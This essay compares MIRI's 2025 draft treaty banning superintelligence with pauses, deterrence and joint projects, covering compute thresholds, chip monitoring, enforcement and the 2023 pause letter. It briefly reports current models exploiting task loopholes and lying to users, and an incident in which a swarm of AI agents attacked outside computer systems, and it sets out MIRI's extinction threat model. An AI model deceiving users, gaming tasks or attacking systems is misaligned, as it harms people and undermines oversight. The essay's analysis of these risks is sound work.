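# MIRI's 2025 call to ban superintelligence, compared with pauses, deterrence and joint projects

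## What superintelligence is and how the proposals arose

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, though many AI companies say they want to build one. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ("the book"). They argued that only a worldwide ban on building superintelligence would prevent human extinction. Two months later MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the idea into a draft treaty ("the MIRI agreement"). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents it in full.

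Many people who take the danger seriously prefer alternatives to a ban. Some would pause development temporarily, add safeguards as models grow more capable, or legally limit how fast development can proceed. Others would have rival states deter one another by threatening sabotage, or would assign development to a joint project among several states.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive tasks. In most accounts, it arrives before superintelligence. The length of the gap between them matters a good deal, and MIRI expects it to be short. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's long statement of its position, gives two reasons. The first is that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI more computing power can be as simple as plugging in more chips. The second is a precedent from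 the board game Go, where programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The precedent seems the weaker reason, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, whereas most scientific work doesn't give such quick, clear feedback.

Engineers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line. A training run is a long automated computation that adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior, until the model does well on its training tasks. Engineers usually measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip,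 performs at best about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that peak speed, the run would take one chip more than 120 years, or 5,000 chips about nine days.

This is why so many proposals count FLOP. Training at the frontier (the level of the most capable models of the day) takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which governments can look for. But FLOP is a crude measure of danger. Algorithms improve, so the same amount of computing yields a more capable model each year, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous one.

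Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. This is hard because training rewards behavior, and nobody can write a goal directly into the finished weights or read from them with any certainty why the model made a given choice. Current models already show the problem on a small scale. Users can word requests to get around a developer's prohibitions, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in a task or lie to the user, despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues take these failures as evidence that the harder problem of aligning superintelligence will not be solved in time. That forecast is an extrapolation, and a reader could reasonably doubt it while accepting that the failures are real.

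Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If AI could automate AI research, this loop might lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. For this reason, the MIRI agreement is meant to halt development before anyone builds an AGI able to do such research.

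By late 2026 AI was helping to speed up its own development, with people still involved. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the scores of Anthropic's models on standard tests had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the speedup came from AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR had models design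 new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that on real work AI manages far shorter tasks than the tests suggest.

### The claim that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding of AI, every human will die. MIRI argues that progress will not stop at human level, and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, because nobody knows how to give it the right ones. In MIRI's view, it would then be capable enough to kill everyone, perhaps to stop people from building a competitor, or perhaps as a side effect of pursuing goals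 that don't include human survival. Because the claim is limited to methods like today's, it leaves open that a better science of alignment could one day make superintelligence safe. The MIRI agreement accordingly postpones superintelligence, potentially for decades, without ruling it out forever.

Few experts are anywhere near that certain, and their estimates vary widely. Many put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, in Scher and colleagues' account. The individual figures they cite are messier than this, partly because they measure different things:

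- In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents, then, did not go as high as 10%.
- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that it "turns out catastrophic".
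- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given 10–25% for something going badly wrong on the scale of human civilization, which need not mean extinction.
- Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable number. In April 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. MIRI quotes both.

These are judgments about a machine nobody has built, and none comes from a testable model. However, the case for the MIRI agreement does not depend on the book's near-certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely.

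Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects this framing, comparing it to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern those companies, and he thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. MIRI could agree that the risk depends on such choices, but its researchers deny that anyone yet knows which technical choices would work on a superintelligence, and much of the dispute over a ban comes from this disagreement.

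### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Suppose the leaders of two companies both think superintelligence might kill everyone. Each would rather both companies stopped than both built it. But each expects that if its company stops alone, the other will carry on and get all the rewards, and the danger will be as great as before. So both carry on. This is a collective-action problem: each company acts sensibly given what the other may do, but both consider the result worse than if both had stopped.

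How hard the problem is to solve depends on how dangerous the companies think superintelligence is. In an example with arbitrary numbers, a catastrophe counts as −100 for each of two companies, winning the race as +20, losing it as −20, and neither company building superintelligence as 0. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning. For simplicity, the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one company builds it or both do.

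| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Both stop | I build, the other stops | Both build | I stop, the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +8 | −10 | −28 |
| 50% | 0 | −40 | −50 | −60 |
| 100% | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

At a 10% risk, building is the better choice whatever the other company does (+8 beats 0, and −10 beats −28). Yet both companies would prefer 0 to the −10 they end up with. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone will not fix it, because each side gains by breaking its promise. At 50%, a company would stop building if it knew the other had stopped, and continues only because it fears the other has not (−50 still beats −60). A reliable way to check on the other side could then be enough. With these payoffs, the change comes at a risk of about 17%. At 100%, which is close to the book's position, a company gains nothing by building,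 whatever the other does. A leader who truly believed Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore have no reason to compete, and the race continues partly because the people running it believe the risk is lower.

*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both companies also had a financial reason to keep going, since they were then preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Elon Musk has indicated that his own company takes part in the race because superintelligence would come even without him.

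Much the same reasoning applies between states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not hold other countries to the same rule, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The two-company example leaves out the option of slowing down a little. In a post of 30 November 2026, reproduced in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A delay of a few weeks sets a leading company back much less than a halt would, so it is weak evidence about whether any company would stop by itself.

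### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: in the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and its co-signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- From 2023: AI companies adopted if-then commitments, promises to adopt set safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a named dangerous capability.
- From 2023: researchers published plans for joint projects, AI development efforts that several states would run or supervise together.
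- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares published the book.
- October 2025: signatories of the superintelligence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.
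- November 2025: MIRI's governance team published the MIRI agreement.
- September and November 2026: Amodei published two essays on pacing, which means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it.

The last entry comes from a new kind of source, the head of an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, but that he has since been persuaded to slow down by AI's growing part in building its successors and by an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He now agrees with MIRI that development is going too fast, but they disagree about nearly everything that should be done about it.

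Five questions make proposals as unlike as these comparable.

1. What triggers it? A ban can start at once. An if-then commitment waits for a test result, and sabotage under MAIM waits for a rival's move.
2. What does it forbid? The answer might be training runs above a certain size, certain kinds of research, the release of a finished model, or only progress above a certain speed.
3. Whom does it bind? A company can bind itself, a legislature can bind the companies in its own country, and a treaty can bind states.
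4. How is it enforced? Some proposals rely on a company's reputation, others on courts, on inspectors who track chips, on sanctions or on force.
5. When does it end? The pause letter named a minimum period, while the MIRI agreement would last until its parties could develop superintelligence safely, and nobody can put a date on that.

The answer to one question limits the answers to the others. For example, Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely AI chips are to spread and AI is to speed up its own development, either of which would make a halt harder to verify. A proposal with a late trigger therefore has to explain how enforcement would still work.

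## MIRI's ban, which starts before any warning

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop all work toward superintelligence now and everywhere, without waiting for an accident or an alarming test result. Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite, worldwide halt in 2023, in his reply to the pause letter. By the end of 2025, two draft treaties had spelled out how such a halt might work.

### The case for stopping first

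Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that some country would refuse to join a ban by arguing that the winner of a race to superintelligence would die along with the losers. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call AI development "a race to suicide" and argue that leaders who understood this would want a treaty, and would help enforce it, out of fear for their own lives.

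MIRI accepts that it may not persuade every leader. A leader who thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power, and a 5% chance of killing everyone, might well build it anyway. MIRI expects other powers to deter such a leader, provided they believe their own survival is at stake and make clear that they would act in self-defense.

How much enforcement a treaty needs depends on how strongly the leading powers believe in the risk. As in the two-company example above, a government that puts the risk at 10% has a reason to sign and may still have a reason to cheat. A treaty would need almost no enforcement if every government were as convinced as Yudkowsky and Soares, but with anyone less convinced it needs inspections and penalties, which take up most of the MIRI agreement.

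Yudkowsky and Soares look to nuclear weapons as a precedent. The world has gone eighty years since the first atomic bomb without a large-scale nuclear war. This is only partly encouraging, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world survived those failures, but if the book is right, it would not survive even one with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues make the same point, so their draft goes further than the nuclear treaty and requires its parties to help others stop superintelligence anywhere in the world, or at least not to obstruct them.

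Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until the danger is clearer, because it may not become clear in time. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so governments cannot pick the last safe moment to stop. If they stop too late, someone may already have trained a dangerous model, and governments then have to control how people run it as well as what people train next. Running a finished model (inference) is harder to police than training, since inspectors would have to pick out the dangerous uses from many harmless ones. Delay also gives states time to build large secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues think probably did not exist in 2025.

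Part of that answer is now out of date. The MIRI agreement would let people keep running existing models, which its drafters thought fairly safe because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously do much to speed up AI research. If METR's finding about Anthropic is right, the models in use by late 2026 clearly did. This supports the warning against delay, but a treaty signed now would probably also have to require monitoring of how people use existing models, which is more invasive than the controls the drafters planned.

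### The book and the two draft treaties

The book only outlines the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 should have to accept international monitoring. Owners could keep their chips as long as inspectors could check that nobody was using them to get closer to superintelligence. Their ban would also make it illegal to keep publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques.

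The book's website has a full draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters warn that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. They set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, twice the book's figure, which they describe as clearly safe. The MIRI agreement has the same fifteen-article structure and the same numerical limits on training and chips. The two drafts differ mainly in who decides and how much research they restrict.

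| | Draft on the book's website | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, at least at first |
| How it decides | Mostly by majority vote | By consensus, so either member can block a decision |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | May go ahead after 30 days unless the agency replies or asks for more time | Need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
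| Restricted research into AI methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency, and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Only improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed |
| Amendments | Any member state can block one | The council alone decides |

Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can respond quickly, and because the United States and China lead the field. But other countries would have to follow rules that those two could change without them. The narrower wording on research is probably easier for scientists to accept, but it leaves more room for dispute over what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically".

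### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

The main limits apply to training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may carry out post-training, which is further training of a model after its initial training.
- Above 10²² FLOP, developers must first show their code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, an agency that the agreement would set up. They need the inspectors' approval, may use only techniques on an approved list, and must stop if the agency sees worrying behavior.
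- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

Scher and colleagues put the top limit a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP it took to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art when they wrote. They set a lower limit for post-training because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, and nobody can recall them, but a treaty could still stop people from modifying them heavily. Everyone could keep using the chatbots they already have. The agency could grant exceptions for safe purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

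For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

To enforce limits on FLOP, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country would have to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few individuals. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters would keep their chips and use them remotely. The threshold of 16 is based on the training limits. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach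 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hobbyist could exceed the lower limit unnoticed but would find it hard to reach the upper one.

Some clusters big enough to break the agreement's main rule could be hard for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to locate, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that it could become quite difficult below 100. By their figures, 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited level in about 12 days, and 100 would reach it in about four months. To find such clusters, they rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory onward, which is feasible because so few companies can make them.

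Besides the training methods in the table, the research restrictions cover techniques for training a model across scattered chips, as well as work on better AI chips and ways of making them. The agency would classify each kind of restricted work as supervised or banned, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or materials science, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and track where they work now. This seems at least somewhat feasible, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work. They concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers, working on a different approach to AI, would be much harder to notice.

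States have restricted research before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government, though no court has settled whether this violates the right to free speech. Scientists have also restricted their own work voluntarily, as in 1975, when biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But AI know-how is already spread across private companies around the world, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, whereas knowledge of the bomb in 1946 was not.

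### Who would decide, and who would enforce

Either member of the Executive Council could veto what the technical agency does. This is meant to reassure two governments that do not trust each other. But a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States could block one in Nevada and China could block one in Xinjiang. To compensate, each country would run its own verification effort with its own intelligence services, and the agency would give both countries everything it learns.

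If a state or company started working toward superintelligence, the parties would normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a party with credible evidence could use force, such as sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing the chips or bombing the data center. It would have to limit harm to civilians, state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and stop once the threat had gone. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to treat the attack as aggression, and the Security Council would review it afterward.

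Countries that never signed could face the same treatment. They would also lose access to AI chips, because the agreement allows only members to own clusters large enough to matter. This would give reluctant countries a reason to join, since members can keep their chips if they accept supervision.

Most treaties don't openly discuss the use of force. Scher and colleagues do so because they think clear threats deter better and written rules make abuse harder. They cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly built and which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But none of their examples involves an attack on a country with nuclear weapons, and the United States and China, the two countries best placed to build superintelligence, both have them. Force is a much less believable threat against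 either country than it was against Iran. The MIRI agreement at least treats sabotage as a backstop for inspections, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage from the start.

A country could leave with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or destroy them in front of inspectors, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues recognize that these terms may not hold. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They mention one stronger option but leave it out of the draft. The United States and China would install switches in each other's clusters that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips.

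### Why restrict research: how fast the limits would wear out

A limit on FLOP alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability had fallen by about 3× a year. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the top limit, and this requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The requirement reaches the 10²⁴ limit after *t* years, where *r*ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log 100 ÷ log *r*. It takes twice as long to reach 10²² FLOP, below which nobody would monitor training.

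| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until a 10²⁶ FLOP capability fits under 10²⁴ | Years until it fits under 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The usual estimates are near the top row. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three: a halving every eight months (about 2.8× a year) from the research group Epoch AI, a guess of about 4× from Amodei, and about 3× from Gundlach and colleagues. The 6× row is a value in between.

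The two fastest rates come from a MIRI researcher's analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The researcher sorted models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on an index of ten common benchmarks. For each score level, the researcher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to see how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels was 16× a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgment was about 60×.

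These figures are uncertain, with rates ranging from about 2× to about 30,000× depending on the score level. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also noted that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it was, but agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress. The researcher's own forecast for the following year was about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly estimates that the requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

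Which rate matters for the ban depends on which danger is being considered. The fast estimates measure catching up, meaning how soon developers can repeat an existing result with less computing power. Catching up is easier than doing something first, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one. They could keep doing this under a ban, since today's large models would still exist. But there is no superintelligence to copy, so the lower rows of the table probably exaggerate how soon someone could train one within the limit. They are a better guide to how soon someone could match today's best models on unmonitored chips. This matters less, because the agreement lets people use today's best models anyway. It still matters somewhat, because someone could use such a model on a hidden cluster to do research that the agreement bans.

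The table assumes that research carries on as it does now, so it shows how long a ban would last if governments limited only FLOP, or if their restrictions on research failed. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits to hold capabilities in place. At 3× a year, the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. At 16× a year, it would have to fall to one after a single year. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an H100 has only about 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so even at the slower rate inspectors would need to watch ordinary home computers within about five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

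Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could undermine the agreement with little warning. A new approach to AI that needs far fewer chips could do the same, so the draft also lets the agency restrict research outside machine learning.

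All this is a good argument that a limit on FLOP needs some limit on research too, but it doesn't show that the research limits would work. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gains may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The agreement's definition of training methods does cover selecting and generating data, but a company that quietly improves its data is presumably harder to catch than one that publishes a new algorithm.

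The thresholds have also been getting looser in effect since MIRI published them, because training has become more efficient. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2026 can achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025. If it improves 16× to 60× a year, the same run can achieve what took between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments that adopted the draft unchanged would therefore get a weaker ban than its drafters intended, and the voting rules could make it hard to tighten. The head of the technical agency could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

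### Why for decades, and how the ban would end

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They do not claim to know that the halt must last decades, and governments can shorten it if the work goes well. They grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might also be too short. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would probably want some years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and concentration of power. Scher and colleagues call it "an irresponsible gamble" to have AI systems do the alignment research during a short pause. Yudkowsky and Soares are also imprecise about the length of a halt, writing that eighty years "might well be enough".

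The only condition for starting the MIRI agreement is that governments are willing to sign it, but its drafters do propose conditions for lifting the ban. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set themselves, and until experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and proliferation, and a single, cautious development project under worldwide monitoring, so the ban would end in something like a joint project.

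None of these conditions appears in the agreement's fifteen articles. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and the United States and China could amend it whenever both wished. The conditions are advice to future governments, which could lose patience and lift the ban sooner.

The condition about alignment is hard to meet because researchers can practice only on models at about the present level while the ban lasts. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest problems to appear only in far more capable systems, where a failure could be irreversible. Success with weak models would be some evidence about strong ones, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Scher and colleagues do not explain what would settle that disagreement.

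### The path there, and what it would cost

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once, and they sketch one possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as first strikes on power grids or hospitals with AI-driven cyberattacks. Each starts tracking its own chips and research.
2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year.
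3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment and on the social problems that superintelligence would bring.
6. Governments allow superintelligence, with the resulting safeguards in place.

The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website comes with a recommendation against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late. Training becomes illegal only at the fourth stage, and during each year spent on the first three, chips spread and algorithms improve, as Scher and colleagues warn. But a government that refused to take any step before the full ban would have no tested way to verify it. MIRI also allows that a crisis or a near miss might prompt governments to act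 quickly. Governments may well need a warning before they agree to the ban, even though its text doesn't require one.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the ban has drawbacks. People would go without whatever benefits more capable AI might bring. The United States would give up its technological lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose sensitive information. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of abuse, because an aligned superintelligence could give its builders unrivaled power, and as few as one to ten people might control it. This argument is weaker than it seems, because MIRI itself thinks the present course is unlikely to produce an aligned superintelligence.

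The draft also compromises on safety. If governments destroyed the existing chips and closed the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips running so that people could keep using current AI. They are optimistic that inspections and political will would make up for the added risk. But they admit that a secret project might still succeed, and that leaders who feared one might be tempted to drop the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

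Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the alternatives, which two of the agreement's drafters had compared six months earlier. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four scenarios. In the one they favor, countries first build an "Off Switch", the means to halt AI on demand, and use it later. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies carry on much as now, and under Threat of Sabotage, states keep progress slow by threatening one another's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control of AI as low for the halt, medium for sabotage and high for the other two. They rate the danger of war as high for both the national project and sabotage, medium for Light-Touch and low for the halt. No alternative scores better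 than the halt on misuse or on the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime. Both researchers already favored a halt, and they seem to rate it as if countries had managed to carry it out. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but their ratings do not reflect that difficulty.

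## The public letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organized the two best-known public calls to halt AI, both far shorter than MIRI's draft treaty. In March 2023 it asked AI labs to pause some of their training for six months, and about 32,000 people signed. In October 2025 it asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, and by August 2026 about 134,000 had signed. The second request is much closer to MIRI's. Lawmakers in London and Washington have since tried to write something like it into law, which required them to decide exactly what to forbid.

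### The pause letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and was published a week later. Its main request was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs would not agree to one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, including work to make existing models safer and more accurate.

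The signatories argued that AI was becoming as good as people at general tasks, while labs raced to build systems that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, or one day outnumber and replace humans. They thought unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used to create them. The signatories agreed and said that this point had come.

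During the pause, the labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments were to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. This was a lot to ask in six months, and there is still no method for showing that a frontier model meets anything close to the "reasonable doubt" standard.

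Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Business Insider counted 1,125 early signatories, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 31 March, FLI claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. Some early names were fakes added by pranksters after the letter leaked early, and FLI then checked the names at the top of the list.

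### What the labs did, and the objections

No leading lab paused. All of them went on to train models more capable than GPT-4, and Musk himself began running an AI company, xAI. The letter had more effect outside the labs. Within days, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt a global framework for AI ethics, but neither step stopped any training.

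FLI had guessed that the labs would like to pause but felt too much competitive pressure to do so. Later remarks by their leaders fit that guess. A March 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the 2023 letter and collects some of these remarks. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Both were describing a collective-action problem, which an open letter could not solve because signing it did not bind a lab or its rivals to pause.

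Critics attacked the request from several directions, and FLI answered many of them in its FAQs.

One complaint was that six months was too short to achieve much. FLI conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that a pause would build the political will for it. When critics worried that other countries would catch up, FLI replied that six months was too short for that. These answers are in tension, since the pause was safe for the leading companies only because it was too short to complete the governance work. If China was six months behind, as Scher and colleagues later estimated, a longer pause would have needed China's agreement, and the letter contained no plan for getting it.

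Critics also pointed out that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure, since most researchers thought it tracked how powerful a model was. This was sensible, and MIRI's draft uses the same measure. But the letter set no limit on computation, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much GPT-4 took, so an outsider could not have told whether a new run broke the pause. FLI replied that very few companies could train such models, so there were few to monitor, but it did not name anyone to monitor them.

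Researchers who study the harms of existing AI, including some the letter cites, objected that talk of nonhuman minds distracted from discrimination, misinformation and the power of large companies. FLI replied that it cared about those harms too and had supported laws against them, including the EU's AI Act. The critics seem to have been right about the main request, since a pause on training larger models does nothing about models already in use. Their objection applies less to the rest of the letter, because liability and outside audits would also help with present harms.

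### Yudkowsky's reply

*TIME* published Yudkowsky's response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, on 29 March 2023 (Yudkowsky, 2023). He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter. He had not signed because he thought it understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it".

Yudkowsky's disagreement began with the phrase "human-competitive". He was concerned mainly with what happens after machines become smarter than people, not with machines that rival them. Futurism quotes his view that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, but that this would require precision, preparation, new scientific insights, and probably not building AI out of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", as all of today's leading models are. He saw no sign that researchers would be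 much readier in the foreseeable future, and on that view a six-month pause would only delay the catastrophe by six months.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for their own militaries. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also track every chip sold and be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules. His most contentious proposal was that nuclear powers accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

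Most of the MIRI agreement is already here in outline, including the falling cap, chip tracking and the use of force. The 2025 draft is milder in that large clusters could keep running under inspection, and a state that used force would have to follow rules about when to attack and when to stop.

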